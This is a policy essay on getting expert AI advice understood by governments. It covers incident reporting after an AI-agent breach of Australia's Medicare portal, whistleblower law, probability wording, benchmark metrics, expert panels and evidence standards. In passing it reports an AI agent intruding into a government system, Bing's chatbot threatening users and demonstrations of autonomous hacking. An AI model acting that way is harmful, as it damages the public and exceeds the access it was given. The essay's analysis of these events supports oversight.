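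OpenAI had access to the top of the Australian government during this time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September and later said Altman hadn't mentioned the breach. Altman may not have known about it. Either way, the meeting gave a decision-maker access to the company's leader, but the relevant knowledge stayed with its security team.

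According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it held back because it wanted to finish investigating first, and it now accepts that it should have told the agencies earlier what it knew. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. Technical teams naturally want to wait for a full account because early findings are often wrong, but the government didn't need one to take the portal offline or start its own checks.

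The prime minister's department reached a similar view. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". It also criticises the government, whose procedures dealt well with ordinary hackers but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident. Officials weren't sure how novel the breach was, so they didn't consider its wider implications early. The AI Safety Institute might have helped them judge its novelty, but was among the last to learn of the breach.

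### Reporting rules and protected disclosure

The review recommends that Australia consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a set time, including cases where a model misbehaves without causing a cyberattack. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations, though at that point it published them without the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also plans a new AI safety regulator and independent checks of frontier models, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports.

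If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within five days of discovering it, the 29 days it took to report would have shrunk to five, and the total from 92 to 68. A deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI hadn't yet noticed the breach. A strict deadline might even discourage companies from searching old test records, since they would have to report whatever they found. Regulators can reduce that risk by also requiring companies to monitor their agents, and by punishing late reports much more heavily than prompt ones.

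The rule would also need to specify who receives the report. Otherwise a company could meet its deadline by writing to a public inbox on a Friday night. A named official with technical staff, a telephone and the authority to call the prime minister's office would have saved most of the last nine days at little cost.

Through incident reporting, officials hear from the company, but not always from its experts. Managers decide what the report includes, and an engineer may think they have left out the worst part. The review suggests staff exchanges with AI companies, which could help engineers and officials get to know one another before anything goes wrong, though exchanges also bring divided loyalties. For an engineer who disagrees with the company, the main route is protected disclosure, or whistleblowing, where the law shields people who report wrongdoing from dismissal and other retaliation.

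The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Under the directive, a national authority that receives a report must normally acknowledge it within seven days. Within three months, or six in justified cases, it must tell the person who reported what it is doing and why. If the authority takes no appropriate action in that time, the person can generally go public without losing the law's protection. A single engineer who reports to a national authority therefore has a firmer right to an explanation than 31 members of the EU's scientific panel have when the AI Office closes their alert.

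Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that this leaves out many of the risks that worried them, which weren't yet regulated. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to tolerate public disclosure where no such process exists. Companies can fairly reply that a single employee may see only part of the evidence, misjudge it and give away trade secrets. An independent body that can read the material in confidence answers much of that objection, if its staff can tell a serious concern from a mistaken one.

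Reporting duties and whistleblower protection also depend on each other. If no law obliged OpenAI to report the breach, an engineer there who believed in late August that Australia ought to know about it would have had trouble showing that the company's silence was wrongdoing, and so might not have had protection. Once a law sets a deadline, missing it is a violation that any employee can recognise and report.

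## Making sure advice is understood

Even if a warning reaches the right minister in time and the minister has a duty to reply, it can fail because the minister misunderstands it. An official understands advice if they can say what follows from it, what would change it and how sure the expert is.

Suppose an adviser tells a minister there is a 15% chance that a new AI model could talk an untrained person through making a dangerous virus, and that a laboratory trial should settle the question by March. A minister who understands this can say that allowing a release before March means accepting a roughly one-in-seven chance that the model has this ability. The minister also knows that the adviser thinks the model probably can't do it, and would drop the objection to its release if novices in the trial did no better with the model than with a textbook.

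A minister can understand advice perfectly and still reject it, perhaps because a one-in-seven risk seems acceptable or the adviser seems unreliable. Agreement doesn't show understanding either, since a minister who replies "I quite agree, this model is dangerous" has agreed with something the adviser never said.

General knowledge of AI is also separate from understanding a particular piece of advice. DeFranco and Biersmith (2024) argue in *Assessing the State of AI Policy* that policymakers need some general understanding of existing rules and guidelines as well as expert opinion. That seems right, mainly because this understanding helps them ask good follow-up questions. But someone may remember or forget what the 15% referred to whether or not they can explain how a neural network learns.

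### Words for odds

Experts often prefer words to numbers when they are unsure, because a number can suggest more precision than they have. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that oversaw such estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed on the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

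Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that tied five phrases to odds. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75% and "probably not" about 30%, each with a margin on either side. They reserved "possible", with no adjective, for things on which nobody could put odds. Some colleagues objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent agreed about the readers and gave up on an official vocabulary. He also noticed a problem that matters for AI. A 30% chance of something grave deserves attention, but a reader told it is "improbable" will probably relax.

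Ten years after the Yugoslav estimate, a vague phrase contributed to the Bay of Pigs invasion. President Kennedy had asked his military chiefs to assess a CIA plan to land Cuban exiles and overthrow Fidel Castro, and they reported that it had "a fair chance of ultimate success". According to *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019), the officer who wrote the report meant this as a warning and put the odds at about three in ten. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, recalled reading it that way. But the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked, and Kennedy came to believe that the chiefs had endorsed it. The invasion went ahead in April 1961 and collapsed within days.

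These recollections all date from after the failure, when everyone involved had a reason to remember being cautious, and the officer gave his figure fifteen years later. But people do interpret "fair chance" very differently. When the forecasting company Good Judgment asks people at its workshops what the phrase means, the answers range from 15% to 75%, according to *vague verbiage in forecasting*. The median is 60%, twice the officer's figure.

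Stating the estimate as a number would not have fixed everything, because Kennedy's advisers also lost sight of what it depended on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in their memorandum that ultimate success would require a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements, and that without either, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. They called the supply arrangements "marginal at best". They had also assessed a different landing site, before planners moved the operation to the Bay of Pigs in March. A reader who knew what would change the chiefs' minds would have asked them for new odds after the move.

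### How people read the climate panel's terms

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses a fixed scale in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 people at an American university sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some saw only the words, some could also consult a separate table of definitions, and others saw a range of numbers printed next to each phrase.

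| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median reading, words only in the sentence | Median reading, numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of all readers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers reduced the share of best guesses that fell outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%. Even with the range printed, at least half the readers put "very unlikely" above 10%.

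The wording of the test may explain part of this. To get enough examples, the researchers rewrote some sentences, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" had a double negative that anyone might misread, such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, and a later survey found the same pattern. It collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, and in every sample people read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). Most took "very likely" to mean about 70%, according to Fordham University.

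### Putting numbers beside the words

The best evidence for printing numerical ranges beside phrases such as "very unlikely" comes from an experiment with the scale American intelligence agencies now use. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) asked 924 people for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could mean, and measured how much their answers overlapped with the official range. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official range is 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover, a score of 53%. Scores averaged 32% among readers who saw only the phrases and 66% among those who also saw the official range in brackets after each phrase.

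Putting the same numbers behind a link, or in a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the phrase, helped much less. Wintle and colleagues report that participants in the multinational climate survey opened the table of definitions only about one time in eight. A glossary at the back of a report on AI risk will therefore do little to help a busy minister understand it.

The gain was smaller in the climate survey, where numbers in the text raised the share of readings that matched the definitions from 27% to 40%. One likely reason is that the IPCC's ranges overlap. "Likely" means anything above 66%, which includes everything that counts as "very likely", whereas each phrase on the American scale has its own range. Budescu also proposes redefining the phrases to fit ordinary usage, and found that this raised agreement from 26% to around 40% without numbers in the text. Some of that improvement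 is automatic, because the new definitions of the extreme phrases are wider and so more readings fall within them.

Experts may not need probability words at all. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 people on NATO's scale, in which numerical ranges, with or without words, worked better than words alone. Words can also suggest things that the expert didn't intend. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought that scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one with "a small probability".

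Nearly all these readers were members of the public. Officials who handle forecasts every week may do better, although Kent's colleagues, who handled forecasts for a living, did not.

How much a misreading matters depends on the decision. Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost £1 billion and prevent an accident costing £20 billion. Delay is worth it if the chance of the accident is above 5%. An adviser who thinks the chance is 3% writes "very unlikely". A minister who takes this to mean 33%, or even 17%, will order a delay that the adviser's estimate doesn't support. Adding the IPCC's "under 10%" wouldn't help, because 5% lies in the middle of that range. The adviser has to write "2–4%". If the break-even point were 50%, all of these readings would lead to the same decision.

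Advisers need to define an event as carefully as they state its probability. Budescu and colleagues point out that readers may disagree about the chance of a "large abrupt" change in ocean currents because they disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. Such phrases are common in AI policy. In "a 20% chance that AI will give meaningful help to terrorists", the number is precise, but two readers could understand "meaningful help" quite differently.

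Numbers can also confuse people who get several at once. In April 2011 President Obama asked how likely it was that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. One CIA officer said 95%, the agency's deputy director said about 60%, and teams with orders to be sceptical gave estimates as low as 30 or 40%. Obama said the estimates left him more confused, and he treated the odds as fifty-fifty. Friedman thinks they pointed to about two-thirds. The CIA's *Review War and Chance*, which is otherwise wary of advice from people who never had to make such decisions, accepts that a leader who asks for numbers should have someone in the room who knows how to use them. That person could have asked why the estimates differed and whether any of them would change what the president wanted to do.

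### Three measures that officials can misread

Much advice on AI includes numbers, which can mislead. At a UN press briefing in July 2026, Maria Ressa said that the best score on a test called Humanity's Last Exam had risen from 8% to 45% in the 16 months to May, according to the UN transcript. The test has 2,500 questions, which experts wrote to be too hard for AI, and the score is the percentage that a model answers correctly.

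AI gets more than half of these questions wrong, but that isn't its error rate in general. The questions were picked because AI couldn't answer them, and they come from so many subjects that no single professor could answer most of them either. Nor does a high score mean that a model can do every easier task. Bengio and colleagues describe AI's abilities as "jagged", because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but still struggle to count the objects in a picture. Ressa offered the score as a sign that progress is accelerating, but two scores show only the average rate of improvement, and showing acceleration takes at least three. A plain version for a minister would be: "AI now answers nearly half of a set of very hard exam questions, up from almost none early last year. This tells us little about how well it would do a particular job."

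A time horizon describes the length of the tasks an AI system can complete. The research group METR, which popularised the measure, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the systems' success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. By spring 2026 the 80% horizon had passed three hours, and later models have gone further.

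Three hours is how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the model can work unsupervised, as an official might assume. The model may finish in a few minutes. It also fails one time in five on tasks of that length, and the tasks are tidier than most office work. The model will complete some much longer tasks too, which matters most when the user loses little by failing. A hacker whose AI succeeds half the time at a day-long task can run it five times, and if the attempts are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will work. An adviser could tell the minister, "On software tasks that take an expert about three hours, this model succeeds four times out of five."

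The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, measures how much arithmetic went into training. A common rule of thumb is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold of 10^25. Training it on twice as much text takes 1.2 × 10^25, which is over. The second model would probably be somewhat better than the first, but there is no sudden change at the threshold. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

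A threshold on training operations does not separate dangerous models from safe ones. Better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations, so the models below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Bengio and colleagues add that much recent progress has come from letting models do more computation while they answer, which a count of training operations does not include. A minister needs to hear something like, "This model is large enough that the law presumes it needs a closer look, but some smaller ones may need one too."

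### Translators and teachers

A minister can't be expected to spot all this alone. Governments usually rely on an intermediary who can discuss the technical work well enough to question the specialists and who knows government well enough to tell which decision is coming. The intermediary condenses a forty-page evaluation to one page, and can ask the specialists beforehand how sure they are.

Intermediaries can also distort advice, especially if they want a particular decision. The CIA, which had designed the Cuban invasion plan, quoted the phrase "fair chance" from the military chiefs' report in its own papers supporting the invasion. An easy safeguard is to have the specialists read the one-page version of their advice before the minister does, so they can say whether it still means what they meant.

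Some governments have tried to teach the decision-makers themselves. In January 1946 Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, was leading a committee on the control of atomic energy that took on five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired them, and Robert Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist. Oppenheimer first taught the others the physics, and they then worked together for about two months. Their report proposed that an international authority should own uranium mines and the plants that could produce material for bombs, and leave safer activities to individual countries. To separate the two groups of activities, the consultants had to know which were dangerous and why.

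Oppenheimer had less luck with a shorter course of a few evenings. Acheson recalled in his memoirs that Oppenheimer came to his house to teach him and a colleague, drew particles on a blackboard, and eventually gave up, saying they seemed to believe that neutrons and electrons were little men. Oppenheimer had succeeded with the consultants over two months, but they also had more industrial and scientific experience. It probably helped that the consultants had to write something together, because a person who has to draft a rule soon finds out what they haven't understood. Acheson could manage without understanding neutrons as long as he knew which plants could supply a bomb.

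Officials who are taught at length by one expert can come to depend on that expert. The consultants' report suggested that treating nuclear fuel in a certain way would make it hard to use in weapons, and scientists had to qualify that claim in public within weeks. Lilienthal was in no position to spot the problem himself, but a second expert who disagreed with the first might have spotted it.

China's leaders use a shorter format. The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions, and the one on 25 April 2025 was about AI. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave a lecture and made recommendations, the members discussed them, and Xi Jinping spoke. Few other countries put a working scientist in front of their whole leadership at once. This way, nobody has to rely on a colleague's summary. But the official account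 can't show how much the members understood, and it is awkward to admit confusion in front of Xi.

An official who watches a live demonstration of a model breaking into a practice network will grasp what "autonomous hacking" means faster than by reading a report. But the demonstration can't show how often the model succeeds. If it succeeds one time in ten, a presenter who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one success to show. The official should ask how many attempts the presenter made, and ideally pick the task.

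In an exercise, officials act out a crisis using the advice they have been given, and a misunderstanding shows up as a wrong decision. The Australian officials who dealt with the Medicare breach were slow to see that an intrusion by an AI agent was a new kind of incident, and an exercise would have let them make that mistake without real consequences. But somebody has to write the scenario, and the players may come away believing it more than the evidence behind it.

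### Asking the official to say it back

The easiest check is to ask the decision-maker to restate the advice. Doctors and nurses do this with patients, who often nod at instructions they haven't understood. Kent discovered his board's problem in a similar way, through a single question about odds in an informal conversation.

Ministers may not like being tested, so an adviser can present the question as a check on how clearly the advice was explained: "I'm not sure I put that well. What would you tell the prime minister?" An official could also write the reasons for a decision in three sentences, covering what the government will do because of the advice, what would make it reconsider, and how likely the experts think the danger is. The experts would then correct the note before anyone signed it. If Kennedy's staff had done this in February 1961, someone would have had to put a figure on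 "fair chance" and mention the uprising.

The method tests only whether the minister understood the advice, not its quality. It works best with one adviser at a time, because a minister who has heard three will tend to blend their views into one that none of them holds.

### AI systems as explainers

Officials can now put their questions to an AI system, which for background knowledge is probably the best teacher most of them have ever had. Unlike a professor, it is available at any hour and will explain the same point as many times as they need. Officials can also ask it basic questions, such as what a parameter is, without anyone else having to know.

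AI is less dependable as a go-between for expert advice, partly because models use words for uncertainty differently from people. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 phrases and used them to interpret models' answers to test questions. By this measure, the models' hedges usually gave some indication of which answers were right, but on one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges were a worse guide than guessing. Models also tended to say "possible" when they were considerably surer than a person using the word would be. GPT-4o is an old model, but *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions and again found that models used them differently from people. The use of "possible" varied most from model to model.

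If an official asks an AI system to summarise a panel's report and it replaces one expression of uncertainty with another, the summary may imply different odds without anyone noticing. Officials can avoid most of these changes by asking the system to copy every probability and condition word for word. When they want the system's own opinion, they should ask for a numerical probability. The best systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters.

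A harder problem is that these systems are very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds. An official who feels that everything is clear after an hour with a chatbot can't tell from that feeling alone whether it came from good teaching or good rhetoric. The company that built the chatbot may also have a stake in the answer, for example if the question is whether to regulate that company.

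An official's understanding can be tested in the same way as with any other teacher. After closing the conversation, the official should explain to a human specialist, without notes, what follows from the advice, what would change it and how sure the experts are. An official who is certain of something the experts consider 60% likely has been persuaded of more than the experts know.

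## Expert disagreement and the limits of expert authority

A minister may understand two advisers perfectly and still find that they disagree. The right response depends on what they disagree about. They may dispute a fact, such as whether a model has ever helped someone build a weapon, or they may accept the same facts but make different forecasts. They may make the same forecast but want different amounts of proof before a government acts. Or they may agree on all of that and value the outcomes differently, so that one would accept slower medical research in return for a smaller risk of disaster and the other wouldn't. Research can settle disputes about facts and narrow disputes about forecasts, but it can't determine how much proof a government should require or which outcomes it should prefer.

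### One sentence with four meanings

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes such as mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter to Governor Gavin Newsom in which members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models.

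| Kind of claim | What the sentence would mean | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | No AI model has caused mass casualties | Records of past incidents |
| Forecast | No model is likely to do so soon | Time, with some earlier guidance from tests |
| Standard of proof | The state shouldn't act on a danger that nobody has observed | A judgement about which mistake would be worse |
| Values | Slower AI development would be worse than a small risk of disaster | A political choice |

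It was true that there was little evidence, and the bill's supporters didn't need to deny it. They were worried about models that companies hadn't built yet, so the disagreement was about what to expect from those models, how much proof to require before acting, and what burdens were worth accepting. But a legislator who heard only that there was little evidence might have concluded that scientific findings contradicted the case for the bill.

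California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In the same message he wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted that line and pointed out that everyone hopes never to have direct evidence of an AI catastrophe. Newsom's two statements are consistent only if evidence can include tests and forecasts as well as past disasters.

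Disagreements about whether evidence is strong enough often conceal disagreements about values. Criminal courts demand more proof than civil courts because jailing an innocent person is worse than wrongly ordering someone to pay damages. Likewise, an expert who tells a minister that the evidence isn't strong enough to act on has weighed the harm of regulating needlessly against the harm of regulating too late. The minister can ask for that judgement separately from the expert's assessment of the evidence.

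Some factual disagreements between experts are smaller than they look. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) compares data from the United States and Denmark. In the American data, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs fell by roughly 15% relative to others. The Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so age could explain part of the gap. Either way, both studies can be right, so a minister does not have to decide which economist to believe.

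Forecasts, by contrast, can differ for reasons that have little to do with evidence. According to Fisher and Severini, Geoffrey Hinton thinks that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in disposition, and has linked his own worry about extinction to being "mildly depressed". A gloomy person can still have good grounds for a forecast, but Hinton's remarks are a reason to ask forecasters for their reasoning and give less weight to their mood.

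### Consensus and published dissent

A panel whose members disagree can work towards a text that all of them accept, or it can publish the disagreement. A joint text has more authority than the members' separate opinions, and makes it harder for a minister to pick whichever expert already agrees with the government. It also gives governments a shared basis for negotiation. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how reports by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, have contributed to agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Once governments have endorsed a report's summary, they aren't supposed to reopen it in the climate talks, so delegates can discuss who should cut emissions without first debating whether the planet is warming.

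The argument for publishing dissent is partly about honesty. Suppose 40 panel members estimate the chance that a new kind of model will cause a disaster, and 30 say 1% while 10 say 25%. The median is 1% but the average is 7%. If a precaution is justified when the chance exceeds 5%, the decision depends on how seriously the minister takes the 10 members who said 25%. A consensus text might truthfully say that most members consider a disaster very unlikely, and the minister would probably do nothing.

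Publishing dissent also helps protect against groupthink. People who expect to sign a joint text have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves, and each may then mistake the others' silence for agreement. If the panel has agreed to print objections, a doubter can raise one without holding up the report.

Bommasani, who mostly admires the IPCC, acknowledges the criticism that its search for consensus leads it to play down extreme possibilities. In 2007, the panel projected that seas would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the panel found too little published research to estimate it. The report disclosed the omission, but the range was much easier to quote than the caveat. This matters for AI because, as Bommasani notes, experts disagree most about the extreme risks.

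Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades exaggerating small scientific disagreements to delay regulation. A panel can make such exaggeration harder by stating how many members hold a minority view and why, so that readers don't mistake two objectors out of forty for half the field.

The IPCC and the two international reports on AI deal with these problems differently.

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI panel |
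|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word | Governments approve the summary line by line, and scientists can veto changes | The chair and writers | The panel's members |
| How it handles disagreement | Fixed terms for uncertainty, and sometimes rival interpretations | Scenarios, forecasts and stated gaps | A list of evidence gaps |
| Whom the text commits | Governments that approved the summary | Nobody | Members, broadly but not on every point |

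Line-by-line approval is slow. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, scientists and delegates haggled over a single adjective before agreeing that humans had a "discernible" influence on the climate. But oil-exporting countries took part in that argument and accepted the result, so they couldn't easily disown it. Governments can weaken a sentence, but the scientists can veto any sentence they consider false. The veto gives less protection against omission, because a cautious summary can leave out findings without containing any errors.

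The International AI Safety Report gives up government endorsement so that its writers can work faster and more freely. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and civil society groups comment on drafts by Bengio and colleagues, but they can't block a finding, and neither can the governments' nominees. The advisers range from Hinton to Arvind Narayanan, who argued in a book he co-wrote that estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is meaningless. People who disagree this much can work together on a survey of the evidence, though they would be unlikely to sign a joint forecast. The 2026 edition was also narrowed to risks from the most advanced systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. This makes the report easier to agree on, but it also excludes the debate about whether those subjects matter more.

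The UN panel has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. In its July 2026 report, the panel claims "a broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues, who complain that the panel has "smoothed" its disagreements, misquote this as saying that no member endorses every point. The panel said only that members need not agree with every point, and some may agree with them all.

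The critics are right about the main problem, though, which is that the panel doesn't say which findings its own members disputed, or how many of them did. It does say where research is inconclusive, such as on whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to faster growth for a whole economy, or how far AI has raised the risk of engineered pandemics. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for calling something a consensus. It could also print the number of dissenters beside each main finding, without naming them.

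### A conference that could look for consensus

Bommasani argues that AI has plenty of people who produce evidence and a few good efforts to summarise it, but no process for finding out what scientists agree on. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, run one. More than 16,000 people from many branches of AI attended in person in 2024, and few other institutions could claim to represent so much of the field. Bommasani wrote before the UN panel existed and, in a later note, treats the panel's role as uncertain.

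Three cheap trials would come first. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite surveys of scientists' views and studies of why results conflict. The main programme would include debates on open questions, with surveys of researchers before and after.

The suggested topics are fairly narrow. One is which tests of AI models are scientifically sound. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to evaluate their models with "state of the art" methods, but nobody has authoritatively said which methods qualify. Another is where to set the thresholds that decide which models a law covers. Some researchers defend thresholds based on the number of training operations, some reject them as a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only alongside other measures.

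Bommasani expects some researchers to object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that peer review at NeurIPS already influences what the field regards as credible, that the conference already accepts papers on policy, and that its scope has widened many times since 1987. Bommasani expects other researchers to object that the field is too divided, and answers that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first and that people who disagree about a danger can still agree on how to measure it. For example, many experts now accept that openly released models should be judged by how much risk they add to what already exists.

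The example also shows that agreeing on what to measure may settle little. Casper and colleagues quote an investor, Martin Casado, who argues that governments should hold off on new AI rules until they understand this added risk. Someone who favours early regulation could accept the same measure but reject the delay.

The bigger difficulty is who would take part. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023, and the conference relies heavily on industry money. Bommasani thinks it could manage these conflicts of interest as it does those in peer review. That seems plausible for judging whether a test is sound, because other researchers can check the answer. It is less plausible for a question such as whether AI will escape human control, and Field's survey suggests that many NeurIPS authors know little of the research on that subject.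 A NeurIPS consensus on tests and thresholds would be valuable, as long as nobody treated it as covering other questions.

### When clear evidence comes too late

Governments can't always wait for experts to agree because, as the UN panel warns, clear evidence may come too late to act on. This problem is known as the evidence dilemma.

Part of the problem is that AI systems can improve faster than governments respond. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Suppose researchers publish firm evidence about models that can do one-hour tasks, and a government takes 18 months to pass a rule in response. If the trend continues, models will by then be doing tasks of about six hours at the slower rate and about 23 hours at the faster one. The rule will be based on good evidence about systems that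 companies have since replaced.

How long to wait depends on several factors, which are easier to separate in an example with invented numbers. There is a 20% chance that a danger is real. If it is real and the government does nothing, it will cause £100 billion of damage. A rule that prevents the damage costs £10 billion. A study will show for certain whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a 60% chance that the damage will happen before the study ends.

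| Policy | Expected cost (£ billion) |
|---|---|
| Never act | 20.0 |
| Wait for the study, then decide | 12.8 |
| Adopt the rule now | 10.0 |
| Spend £1 billion on faster evidence, then decide | 6.6 |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if the study finds no danger | 6.0 |

If q is the chance that the study comes too late, waiting for it costs 0.2 × (100q + 10(1 − q)), or 2 + 18q. Waiting is cheaper than a permanent rule when q is below about 44%. In the table, the extra £1 billion cuts q from 60% to 20%. The last row assumes that a rule repealed after the study costs half as much as a permanent one.

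Two experts who agree that the danger has a 20% chance of being real could therefore recommend opposite policies if they disagree about how soon it would strike. The case for acting early also depends heavily on whether the government will repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues warn that early measures can become entrenched, which here would raise the cost of acting now from £6 billion to £10 billion. An expiry date in the law would help, because politicians would then have to vote to keep the rule.

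The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It recommends tests in which models carry out realistic tasks, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. All three provide evidence sooner, and they help most with harms that start small and grow, such as fraud. Monitoring would detect nothing before a disaster that had no smaller precursors, although tests might still reveal the ability that makes it possible.

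### Two approaches to evidence-based policy

Seventeen researchers published an article in 2024 calling for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal" policies, the risks those policies address should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that too high a standard would make governments neglect some risks altogether.

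One reason is that the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a full account of what went wrong when its Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about whether a model makes openly prejudiced statements than about subtler biases in how it describes people.

Unprecedented harms are harder still to assess, because a good record is weak evidence about rare failures. Casper and colleagues mention the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had the same chance of failure, nine successes would rule out only failure rates above 28%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Even the 24 successful flights of the whole shuttle fleet would rule out only rates above 12%.

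Their other main argument is historical. They print the letter about the California bill beside testimony on tobacco from 1965 and a paper against climate action from 1990, and invite readers to guess which is which. The striking resemblance proves less than it seems to, because people with sound doubts about a weak claim would also ask for more evidence. But it does show that readers need to know who is asking before they can take such a request as a sign of scientific caution. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 authors in 2024 had company ties that the article didn't disclose.

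Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for process regulation, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

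They answer two objections. The first is that paperwork burdens developers, and they reply that the biggest companies have already promised to do much of it. This defence is weaker for smaller companies, which have made fewer promises and have fewer lawyers. The second is that reporting rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if lawmakers found the reports persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy is meant to work. That is a good answer, although lawmakers can misread a report.

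In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani, the 2024 article's lead author, and 19 colleagues published a successor in *Science*, *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani acknowledges that people have used calls for evidence to stall regulation. The *Science* article mainly argues that policy should speed up the production of evidence, so that a lack of it doesn't paralyse governments. It recommends more disclosure by companies, outside testing before release, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

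These proposals overlap a good deal with the 15 goals. Casper and colleagues were criticising the earlier article, so the two papers aren't really opponents. Some of the same researchers had also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after his veto and which treats predictions and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms already observed. A government that wants to act on what the two sides share could start with disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting.

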